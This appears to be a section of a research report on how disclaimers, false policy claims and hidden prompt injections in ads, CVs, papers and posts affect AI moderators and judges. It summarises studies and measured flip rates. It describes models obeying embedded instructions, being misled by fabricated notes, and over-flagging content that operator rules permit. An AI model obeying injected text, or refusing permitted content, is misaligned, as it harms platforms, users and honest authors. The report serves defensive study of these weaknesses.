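Moderation is usually like the second case. If the word "educational" gave a post a better chance of approval than silence did, every author who wanted approval would write it, including violators, and it would no longer help the moderator tell them apart. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, every statement that authors actually use must give the same chance of approval. Wolitzky lists this case, in which the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one, as having no informative equilibrium.

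Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when two sides' preferences partly agree, messages between them can convey rough information even if lying carries no direct penalty. The messages can convey more information as the preferences become more similar.

In a standard version of their model, suppose a platform chooses how widely to show a surgery video, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The platform wants the reach to equal the video's suitability score, which only the uploader knows, and all scores are equally likely. The uploader wants a reach 0.1 higher than the score. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual reach and the reach it wants. The platform can't rely on the uploader to report the exact score, because the uploader would gain by exaggerating it.

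The uploader can still credibly say whether the score is below or above 0.3. The platform responds by setting reach to the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. An uploader whose score is exactly 0.3 wants a reach of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so uploaders with lower scores prefer the first response, those with higher scores prefer the second, and nobody gains by lying. In general, each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Once the bias reaches 0.25, a second interval no longer fits and the platform learns nothing from the uploader's statement.

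If a platform can only allow or remove a post, such compromises are impossible. Age restrictions, which YouTube may add to videos it exempts, could make some possible. A surgeon lecturing to colleagues loses little from an age restriction, but someone posting the same footage to shock teenagers loses the intended audience. A platform that offered restricted approval might therefore get more honest descriptions from authors who are content with it.

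*Sorting through Cheap Talk* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2021) found that statements that cost nothing to make improved matches in an online labour market. Employers stated what type of worker they wanted, and the researchers showed these statements to job-seekers for only some of the employers. Job-seekers who saw the statements applied to more suitable employers and adjusted their wage bids. Employers had a reason to be truthful because lying would have attracted the wrong applicants, whereas a scammer may benefit from lying to a moderator.

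Even if a poster wants approval whether or not the post breaks the rules, they can still usefully say which exception to consider. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two products and would be equally happy to sell either. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie about the comparison. Likewise, someone who posts a real parody gains nothing by calling it news. The label can point the moderator to the right exception, but it can't show that the exception applies, because a violator would also name whichever exception the post most resembles.

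### What copying does to a disclaimer

People who write posts may take a while to reach an equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A disclaimer can therefore be good evidence as long as few violators write one.

In a hypothetical queue of 10,000 flagged posts, 3,000 fall under an educational exception and 7,000 violate the rules. A statement of educational purpose appears in 60% of the exempt posts (1,800) and 3% of the violating ones (210). A post with the statement is therefore exempt with probability 1,800/2,010, or about 90%. Without it, the probability is 1,200/7,990, or about 15%.

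If the moderator had no other evidence and removed everything, it would wrongly remove all 3,000 exempt posts. Allowing the posts with the statement would keep 1,800 of those exempt posts but also let through 210 violations. Many platforms would accept that trade, which is a good argument against ignoring the statement.

Now let a share q of violators write it, while honest authors behave as before:

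P(exempt | statement) = 1,800 / (1,800 + 7,000q).

| Share of violators who state an educational purpose | Violating posts with the statement | Chance that a post with the statement is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 210 | 90% |
| 10% | 700 | 72% |
| 26% | 1,820 | 50% |
| 60% | 4,200 | 30% |
| 90% | 6,300 | 22% |

When 60% of violators use the statement, they use it as often as honest authors do. A post with the statement then has a 1,800/6,000, or 30%, chance of being exempt, the same as a flagged post chosen at random. Allowing every post with the statement still saves 1,800 exempt posts, but now lets through 4,200 violations. If more than 60% of violators use the statement, a post that includes it is less likely to be exempt than a random flagged post.

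The moderator can't tell from a single post which row of the table applies. If it learned to rely on the statement when the figure was 90%, it will keep relying on it until someone measures again. The platform needs people to regularly judge a sample of posts with the disclaimer, looking for independent evidence of the claimed purpose.

### Rules that reward disclaimers

A rule that exempts posts because of their stated purpose gives violators a reason to state one. Platforms also have to publish such rules, or honest authors won't know what to write. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 YouTube explained its criteria for exceptions in more detail across several policies. The added detail helps violators as well as teachers. In October 2026 CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism,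 sent the Oversight Board a comment, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, that includes disclaimers among the methods people use to evade moderation.

Honest authors will also respond to the rule. If all 3,000 exempt posts in the example carried the statement, along with 60% of the violating ones, then 42% of posts with the statement would be exempt, and every post without it would be a violation. But in practice some authors never read the rules, and a moderator that treated a missing statement as proof of a violation would mostly punish honest people who hadn't read them.

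Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a similar problem with classifiers whose subjects adapt to them. A decision maker who can only adjust the classifier has to give less weight to any feature that is easy to fake, or discard it, even if it is predictive. They propose adding audits, in which the decision maker sets a probability of detection and a penalty for each such feature. Lenders already verify income, and tax authorities audit returns. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies a related setting in which people can lie freely about their competence but risk punishment if caught.

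A platform can deter false disclaimers by auditing some of them and penalizing the false ones it finds. Suppose approval is worth 10 to a scammer, and the platform audits 5% of disclaimers, always detecting a false one and removing the post. The expected gain from lying is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and the scammer is caught only 5% of the time, so the penalty has to exceed 190 to make lying unprofitable. If the platform audits half of all disclaimers, a penalty just above 10 is enough. Deciding what to audit gets harder when authors can choose among several overlapping claims. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that finding the best allocation of a limited number of inspections is then NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

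Penalties for lying don't make every statement honest. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) analysed senders who faced larger penalties for bigger lies. Almost all of them still exaggerated, though less as the penalties rose. The receiver discounted what they said, so a sender who didn't exaggerate would have looked worse than the truth warranted. In moderation, a teacher who accurately called a clip "partly educational" could be treated less favourably than someone who called a similar one "strictly educational".

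A false statement can also help the moderator identify a violation, because the rest of the post may contradict it. Suppose that 60% of violators in the example have copied the disclaimer, and that a check finds a contradiction, such as a purchase button on a supposed lesson, in 80% of their posts. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the exempt posts with the disclaimer. Then 1,710 exempt and 840 violating posts with the disclaimer pass the check, so 67% of those that pass are exempt, compared with 30% before the check.

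Both replies depend on showing that the statement is false. A platform can penalise a seller who invents a hospital's endorsement, but it can rarely prove that someone didn't mean to educate. Penalties also do little to deter someone who opened an account that morning. Platforms could reserve exceptions based on stated purpose for established accounts, but someone who joined today to post footage of a massacre would then have less protection than a channel with a million subscribers.

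## Has this been seen on live platforms?

Unit 42 has found a real advertisement much like the fictional one for the electricity gadget. In December 2025 it reported a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. Hidden text on the page told an AI advertisement reviewer to approve the page and claimed that a compliance team had already validated it. Unit 42 published a longer account on 3 March 2026 in Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents*. It knew of no earlier report of a real attempt to get a scam past an AI advertisement reviewer in this way.

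### An attempt with an unknown result

The page contained 24 attempts, which its author had labelled by method in the code. Most pages in Unit 42's data (75.8%) had only one. Adding more attempts takes a scammer almost no effort, and only one has to sway a model. The labels suggest that someone worked through a list of known techniques, or had a program do so, but they don't show whether the author ever tested the page on a real reviewer.

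Unit 42 observed the page and its hidden text, but it did not name an advertising network that had received the advertisement or show that a model had read the text and returned a verdict. It said it was "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking system.

Some accounts of the case did not make this distinction. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* presented it as the first known case of hidden prompts beating a commercial moderation system. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* made the vaguer claim that an AI agent "still reads and follows" prompts that human visitors barely notice. Unit 42 is partly to blame, because it called the case a real-world "bypass" in its own heading. It also rated this type of attack as high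 severity, but based its ratings on attackers' aims because it had little information about which attacks worked.

Getting past AI content moderation was the third most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 9.5%, after making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 gave no total, so 9.5% could mean 2 cases out of 21 or 2,000 out of 21,000. The figure is also a share of detected attacks, not of advertisements, so a platform can't use it to estimate how often its moderator will encounter such an attack.

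### Attempts on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reviewed the matches partly by hand. Fewer than half were genuine, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. The researchers confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

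Most of this text came from the people who ran the websites. Only 220 instances (1.8%) were in comments and other user contributions of the kind social networks moderate. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties had placed on someone else's site, such as job postings.

After adding about 3,300 instances from two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues sorted the text by purpose. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt any machine that read the page. Thousands more were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. The researchers derived the categories from the text, and none of them was evading a moderator. Some attempts at evasion could be among the 2,632 instances with no clear purpose, but they can't have been common in this sample.

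Google searched the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of instructions to steal data or delete files. It described the attempts as unsophisticated and found that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had described what the instructions would do if they worked.

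For content moderation, the most important limit of Google's search is that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so it is a poor place to look for posts aimed at a social network's moderator. It may also miss scam pages that are online for only a few days. Google wrote that people had already observed prompt injections on social media and that it was leaving them for a separate study.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint, describes ten cases from live websites but doesn't measure how common they are. They include an instruction to send $5,000 and a request for a poem about corn. The payment case also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' examples together would count it twice. None of the ten claimed that a moderator had approved anything. Two tried to make a model refuse to respond, which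 Sewani thought could be used against moderation systems. Whether that would help someone get a post past moderation depends on what the platform does when its moderator returns no verdict.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani took the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but copying explains it at least as well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their instances, and people can copy a template from a public post without belonging to any organisation.

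All three searches looked for stock phrases, so they were much better at finding embedded instructions than other self-justifying content. Khodayari and colleagues searched mostly for phrases that order the model to abandon its task, which helps explain why 99% of their instances contained such an order. The 99% figure is therefore weak support for their conclusion that authors usually try to replace the model's task rather than persuade it subtly. A search program also can't distinguish a false statement that a post is satire from a true one. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these searches about how often authors make false claims about policy or context, which may well be more common than embedded instructions because they need no technical knowledge.

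### Job applications

Job applicants have a similar incentive when a model helps decide which applications go further, because they benefit from a favourable verdict whether or not it is deserved. The Star (2025) reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Some hidden prompts got through and were discovered only later.

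Other estimates vary widely. The hiring platform Greenhouse found AI prompts and similar tricks in 1% of applications, according to The Independent, but Fortune (2025) reported a Greenhouse survey in which 41% of American job seekers admitted using hidden text or prompt injections to get past AI filters.

These numbers measure different things. ManpowerGroup counts hidden text of any kind, and even before language models arrived, applicants hid keywords for older software to read. Greenhouse's lower figure is a share of applications, while its higher one is a share of people. If 41% of applicants each tried the trick in one application out of 40, about 1% of applications would contain it. The detector may also miss many attempts, or some respondents may have misunderstood the question. None of the three figures is a reliable estimate of how many people write to content moderators.

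Researchers at the job site Indeed published excerpts from real CVs but did not say how many they had found. Most of the examples in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy) combine an order to disregard earlier instructions with a statement that the candidate is excellent. The advertisement for military glasses similarly combined an order with a reason to think the decision was easy.

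Evidence that hidden prompts help job applicants is weak. HRreview repeated the story of a graduate who applied for 60 jobs and heard nothing, then got several interviews after adding prompts to her CV. She might have applied for different jobs the second time or improved the rest of her CV, and nobody sent both versions to the same employers. Failures are easier to document. In September, Srivastava (2026) described an application for a legal and compliance job in which the company's chief executive found about 1,500 characters of hidden text.

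Recruiters are more likely than platforms to catch these attempts, because someone usually reads a promising CV before hiring its author and may notice the hidden text. If a moderation model approves a post, a human reviewer may never see it.

### Papers sent for peer review

Academic authors have tried the same thing. In July 2025, Lin identified 18 arXiv preprints with hidden text asking AI reviewers for praise or acceptance (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Much of the wording was nearly identical, which Lin took as a sign that authors had copied it from one another. Searches of four other preprint servers found no such papers. Lin regarded 18 as a minimum, because authors can include such text in a confidential submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

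Some authors said they were only trying to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubted this because all 18 papers contained requests for a favourable review, when a request that didn't benefit the author could have served as a trap.

Conference organisers have since set real traps. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who helped run the machine-learning conference ICML, explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they hid an instruction in every submitted paper. It asked any language model writing a review to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000. The phrases helped them identify 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had used language models after agreeing not to. They checked each review by hand and put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

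This is the best field evidence that ordinary models follow instructions inside documents they are supposed to assess, but it does not show that the instructions can change a verdict. A model can include two harmless phrases and still write an honest review, so it has less reason to refuse than if an author demands acceptance. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't calculate a success rate for live reviews because they didn't know how many reviewers had used a model and escaped detection. In their earlier tests, most models had complied more than 80% of the time.

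The organisers' traps also made attacks harder to count, because planted text can be mistaken for an attack. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planted hidden text in 2026 too. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one NeurIPS reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the text. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Text aimed at a model on a website may also come from someone other than the person whose content is under review.

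Some conferences have also begun using AI reviewers openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave 22,977 papers an official AI review alongside the human ones. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so an author could have tried to influence their wording but had no automated decision to change. A moderation model that removes or approves posts by itself is a more valuable target.

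### Why the evidence is thin

None of these counts comes from a social network's own moderation queue, which would have the most useful data. Platforms that run their own advertising systems typically have more data than those that don't, according to interviews the Integrity Institute described to the British regulator Ofcom. Outsiders sometimes learn what that data contains only through leaks. For example, Reuters obtained internal documents with an estimate that Chinese advertisers spent more than $3 billion on scams and other banned advertising on Meta's platforms in 2024, according to AdExchanger's *Why Meta Doesn’t Mind A Scam; Working Backwards into AI Prompts* (2025).

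Even organisations that publish enforcement totals may not break them down usefully. In its review of the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reported rejecting 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural or content violations. It attributed part of the total to invented references but gave no number for hidden prompts. Organisations also have reasons for secrecy. The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss their hidden prompts in detail without making them less effective, and a platform could say the same about how it detects evasion.

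Successful attacks are particularly hard to recognise, because an advertisement that fools the moderator looks like any other approved advertisement. Even if a running advertisement contains hidden text, it might have been approved without it. *The Scam Ad Machine*, by the consumer security company Gen, estimated that roughly one in three advertisements approved on Meta's platforms in the UK and the EU was a scam. If that is even approximately right, many scams get approved without hidden text. A platform could test whether the text made a difference by giving its moderator the same advertisement with and without it, several times each. Outsiders can't run that test on the system that made the decision.

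The companies that do publish cases also choose which ones to report, and several sell protection against them. Sewani's article ends by assuring Forcepoint customers that they are protected, and Forcepoint later called the ten cases "working attacks", although the original article contains no evidence that any of them worked. Unit 42's caveat is more credible because a confirmed success would have been a better advertisement for its products. But the caveat dates from March 2026, before the reported expansion of language-model review at Meta, so it is weak evidence about how often such attacks succeed now.

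## How often does an argument inside the content change the verdict?

Outsiders can't test a platform's moderator on the same advertisement with and without its hidden text, but researchers can run that comparison on models they choose. In one of the most careful experiments of this kind, adding a single passage reversed from none to a fifth of a model's correct safety verdicts, depending on the model and the passage. The model in these experiments reads the argument before it decides, whereas Lu and colleagues sent their rebuttals after a first verdict.

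An author who makes a claim about the rules is also counting on the model to follow rules, and models don't always do so.

### When the rule differs from what the model learned

*GMP*, published in March 2026, tested over 20 models on 3,400 short texts, split between two tasks. The first task used 1,400 texts and a fixed list of 12 policies, and the model had to name every policy that a text broke. Of the 980 texts that broke a policy, 81% broke more than one, partly because the researchers used another model, Grok-3, to merge short fragments into longer texts.

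Models were worse at finding rare violations than common ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every category counted equally, which gave the 34 cases of drug abuse as much weight as the 575 insults. Someone who argues away the obvious violation in their post could benefit, because the model may not notice a second, rarer one.

The second task used 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, one each for comments on a news livestream, chat during an esports match, reviews on a shopping site and discussion on a coding platform. Each set forbade certain combinations of an action (such as insult or hate) and a target (such as nationality or religion), and allowed everything else. For example, the shopping site banned all insults, while the esports chat banned only those based on gender. The model had to classify whether a text broke the rules in force.

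Models often flagged offensive texts even when the rules allowed them. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. GPT-4o mini flagged one insulting text on the grounds that the rules did not permit insults, when they did. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the joke about millennials that Claude Sonnet 4 had passed under the same rules. The researchers call this alignment inertia. Safety training has led the models to treat certain language as harmful, and they continue to do so when the supplied rule differs.

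The drop in precision is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because precision also depends on how much the rules forbid. Suppose a moderator catches 90% of forbidden posts and wrongly flags 20% of permitted ones, whichever rules apply. If 450 of 1,000 posts are forbidden, it flags 405 posts correctly and 110 wrongly, a precision of 79%. If only 150 are forbidden, it flags 135 correctly and 170 wrongly, and precision falls to 44% although the moderator is no worse at applying the rules. General insults were the most common violation in the benchmark, so a rule set that allows them leaves far fewer posts to flag correctly.

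On the other hand, the benchmark may understate the inertia. Three models (DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) produced most of the labels, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed, so the benchmark could count a tendency the models share as correct. The researchers also left out OpenAI's gpt-oss models because they often returned no verdict. The smaller one returned none for about 92% of the texts in the first task.

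The leading models tested in *GMP*, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, have all since been replaced by newer ones. But Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in some later models. They rewrote their policies in invented terms so that a model could not rely on familiar ideas of harm. GPT-5.5 then identified exactly the right violations in 12.9% of cases, down from 35.3% with ordinary wording, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7%, down from 30.4%.

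An invented vocabulary also makes a policy harder to read, so habit can't explain the whole drop. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on these policies. It raised a partial-credit score by 14.5 points, compared with 5.5 points on policies with exceptions in ordinary wording. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from too little reasoning about the policy rather than from a habit the model can't set aside.

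Strong habits can make a model ignore both true and false permissions. If a player insults an opponent in a chat that allows insults, the model may remove the message even though the operator's rules permit it. If someone posts the same insult on a shopping site that bans insults and claims that the rules allow it, the model may remove that too, this time correctly. A platform that tested only the second case would mistake the model's habit for resistance to manipulation.

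A test could reveal more by putting the same permission in the operator's rules in one case and only in the post in the other. A good moderator changes its verdict in the first case and keeps it in the second. A model that flags the insult in both cases may not take permissions into account at all.

### False claims in front of the text

The appendix to *GMP* tests false claims and instructions, but only on DeepSeek-v3.1, which is now superseded, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers put a fixed passage in front of each text and compared the results with those for the texts alone. In the first task they tried four passages:

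| Added passage | Kind of statement | F1 (all labels equal) | Violations found | Harmless texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.83 | 86% | 97% |
| Denial that the text breaks any policy | Policy claim | 0.81 | 83% | 96% |
| Claim that the text is fiction or educational | Context claim | 0.79 | 80% | 93% |
| Order to reverse the labels | Embedded instruction | 0.79 | 78% | 89% |
| Order to act as a model without safety rules | Embedded instruction | 0.70 | 64% | 72% |

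The two claims did less damage than the order to play a role. But the role-play order also raised the share of harmless texts the model flagged from 3% to 28% (last column). It seems mostly to have confused the model, which is not what an author seeking approval wants. A model that obeyed the order to reverse the labels would also flag harmless texts, so in that case the flags don't by themselves indicate confusion.

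The fourth column averages the share of each text's violations that the model named. It also doesn't show how many violating texts got through, because a text that broke two policies could lose one label and still count as unsafe. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant passage of similar length, so the small effects of the denial and the context claim could come from the extra text alone.

The passage in the second task combined a status claim, a false notice that the rules were suspended and the text was exempt, with an embedded instruction to pass the text. Average F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.58, and the researchers concluded that the model struggled mainly with applying changing rules, rather than with resisting such notices.

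Their own figures suggest a larger effect. Average precision was 0.44 without the notice and 0.45 with it, and recall follows from the other two measures:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1).

This gives a recall of about 94% without the notice and 82% with it, so the model may have missed about one in eight of the violations it had been catching once the notice was added. The estimate is rough because rounding alone could put the drop anywhere between about 5 and 21 points, and both inputs are averages over four rule sets. Still, F1 is a poor measure of this attack because the model was already flagging more permitted texts than forbidden ones, and any wrong flags that the notice removed would have helped offset the missed violations in the score.

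### One added passage, several safety judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, directly measured how often verdicts changed. They took 600 chatbot replies to harmful requests, half of them harmful and half refusals, and added fixed passages without altering the original text. Eight automatic judges, two of them the same model with different instructions, decided whether each reply was unsafe. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had used a similar method with apologies and fake sources.

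For a harmful reply, the flip rate is

flip rate = P(judged safe with the passage | judged unsafe without it).

The researchers also showed most of the judges the same unaltered reply three times and recorded how often the verdicts differed. A flip rate below this level could be due to chance. Two of the passages made new claims. One said the material was for a university course and an authorised exercise, and the other was a short refusal placed before the harmful text.

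| Judge | Course claim | Short refusal | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The course claim is more relevant to moderation than the refusal, since people rarely begin a post by refusing to write it. It hardly affected most of the judges, but it raised the number of harmful replies that Llama Guard 4 missed from 23 of 300 to 56. In 11.9% of cases the verdict flipped on all three repeats, so running the model again would not have helped in those cases. Flips were most common for replies about privacy (35%) and disinformation (33%). None occurred for malware, perhaps because harmful code is easier to tell apart from the claim placed before it.

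Zhou and colleagues also tried passages that they regarded as pure tone, such as moralising and ethical reflection. These flipped 2.1% of verdicts for GPT-4o mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, while passages with new claims flipped 6.2% and 5.3%, so the claims seem to matter more than the tone. However, one of the "tone" passages was a disclaimer about educational purposes, which this report counts as a context claim. It flipped 2.2% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, far fewer than the more specific claim about a course.

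Self-justification sometimes backfired, because an author who apologises for dangerous material also tells the judge that it is dangerous. With the same disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies that it had missed without it, and still caught all the others it had caught before. A warning at the end of the reply led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 that it had missed.

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is encouraging because it is a reasoning moderator. Its policy in this test said to judge content and not tone, but GPT-4o mini had the same instruction and still fell for the refusal, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the difference. (A shorter instruction cut GPT-4o mini's flip rate to 1.7%.)

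But that policy had no exception for education, so the course claim would have been irrelevant even if true, and a model could get every case right by ignoring it. A policy like YouTube's has such an exception, and this model handles exceptions poorly. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it got only 2.3% of cases exactly right once exceptions were added, about as bad as the larger version. Its resistance to an irrelevant claim is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a relevant one.

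The judges were mostly small or mid-priced models, and GPT-4o mini was already old when the paper appeared. The replies came from even older chatbots. Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts, confirmed 90 as errors by the judge, and traced the other 10 to wrong labels in the source data.

### Reasons and rhetoric

The best-known experiment on persuading a model judge is about grading mathematics. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions that each contained a deliberate error, then had 14 models grade them from 0 to 5. The models graded each solution both without persuasion, as a control, and with one of seven kinds added. These included flattery, an appeal to pity, a claim that an expert had approved the solution and a claim that the grader had approved similar work before. None of the seven is an instruction.

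The largest increase in the detailed results was 8%. After the claim about its earlier approvals, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the average grade it gave on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. In a separate test, pairs of techniques raised the grades given by Qwen 2.5 14B by up to 10.6%. A change of 0.3 points would flip a pass-or-fail verdict only for solutions near the threshold, and these graders were already giving flawed solutions more than half marks.

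Hwang and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-4o don't support this well. Across seven techniques and six sets of problems, persuasion raised the average grade GPT-4o gave in 14 combinations and lowered it in 28. Telling GPT-4o that most people agreed with the solution lowered the grade on all six sets. Claiming expert approval, which is close to a status claim, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades on every set but lowered GPT-4o's on five of the six. Newer models have superseded all 14 models tested, so the experiment is better evidence that models differ than of how current ones behave.

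An experiment with newer models found larger effects from plainer text. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given an ordinary justification and 29.9% when given text written to persuade.

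The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between how rhetorical the text sounded and how well it worked. Its success depended on whether the explanation supported the particular answer. Of the wrong answers that judges had confidently rejected, they accepted 36–39% when given a plausible explanation but only 10% when given a generic one with no details of the case. They rejected more answers when the explanation was borrowed from another question. The generic and borrowed explanations are the kind of control that *GMP* lacked, and they rule out extra text as the main cause of the changed verdicts.

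The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with an ordinary justification instead of 23.3%. To separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers that it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts more answers of both kinds. Explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average and left d′ about the same.

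If moderators respond similarly, a plausible explanation would help honest authors and violators alike. A platform would have difficulty detecting this from overall accuracy. In this experiment, accuracy fell by less than two points because extra correct approvals offset most of the extra wrong ones. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on the harm involved. Approving a few more misleading advertisements might be acceptable if it meant fewer wrongful removals, but the same trade would be hard to defend for instructions on making weapons.

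The effect was much smaller in the strongest models. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points in the eight open models, all fairly small, when they were shown an explanation. It fell by 4 to 13 points in four of the six commercial models and rose in the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Persuasive text sometimes misled judges even on easy questions. They answered these correctly 93% of the time themselves, but the text cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

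### When the model has a policy or can check

Customer-service agents resemble moderators more closely in one respect, because they apply a company's written policy to people who want a particular decision. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested them with simulated customers who falsely claimed to be eligible for changes that the policy forbade. An agent with no special protection made the forbidden change in 20% of trials, and the best-protected system, which required evidence from the company's own records, did so in 8.7%. The customers gave reasons rather than instructions, but they did so in conversation, not inside a piece of content. Working out how many of the changes the false claims caused would also require the rate for customers who ask for the same thing without giving a reason.

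Success rates can be much higher when the model's task assumes that a document is accurate. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) put prompt injections into industrial documents that models used for work such as customs classification and quality inspection, and 65.1% of 3,000 trials succeeded. Injections that tried to falsify the output succeeded most often, at 74% to 97% depending on the task. The overall rate is a poor guide to moderation, because a moderator reads an advertisement to decide whether to believe it, while someone filling in a customs form has little reason to doubt the specification sheet. But a platform that has one model summarise posts for another may run a similar risk.

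Letting the judge check the facts doesn't always help either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows moved by another program had arrived. But a false pre-screening note, supposedly from an expert, led it to fail the work, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. Checking had protected the models in Liu and Gao's code experiments from false alarms, but this judge gave the note more weight than its own findings. This is a single example, and such a note might have less influence if it appeared inside the material under review.

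### Authors who can try again

Most of these figures are averages for passages that the researchers fixed in advance, but a real author can choose which passage to use. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) compares an attacker who picks a persuasion technique at random with one who knows which version of a claim will do the most damage. It also avoids much of the problem of extra text because it rewrites each claim instead of adding to it, which lengthens the claim by fewer than 1.5 tokens on average.

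The difference between the two attackers could be large. If each of ten arguments had an independent 5% chance of getting a post approved, at least one would work about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice the chances are not independent, because if one argument fails, the post is probably a clear violation for which the others would fail too. Repeating the same argument helps even less against a model as consistent as Llama Guard 4.

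An adversary also can't easily predict which argument will work best. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the most effective techniques varied considerably from judge to judge, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, different passages had the largest effect on GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4. An adversary would have to find out by trying, so the number of edited versions a platform lets someone submit, and whether it links them to one another, could matter as much as the flip rate for any single argument.

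## What happens when someone disputes the verdict after it is given?

After a moderator gives a verdict, a human reviewer may disagree with it, the author may appeal, or another user may report a post that the moderator approved. The platform could then return the case to the language model, which would read its own earlier verdict alongside the objection. Constantin reported that appeals at Meta often go to AI, so this may already happen there.

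Lu and colleagues tested how easily a false objection overturns a correct verdict. They gave a model a text and a one-sentence definition of hateful content, and asked it to answer with one word, "hateful" or "normal". Then they showed it the text and definition again, along with its earlier label and a note supposedly by a trained human annotator. The researchers had fabricated the note, and it always argued for the wrong label. The model then gave a second verdict in the same format.

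The notes were of two kinds, whitewashing and smearing. Whitewashing means arguing that violating content is acceptable, for instance by presenting a hateful text as humour or as talk within a group. If it works, the platform leaves hate speech up. Smearing means arguing that acceptable content is a violation, for instance by reading coded hostility into a harmless remark, and the platform removes a post that broke no rule if the argument succeeds.

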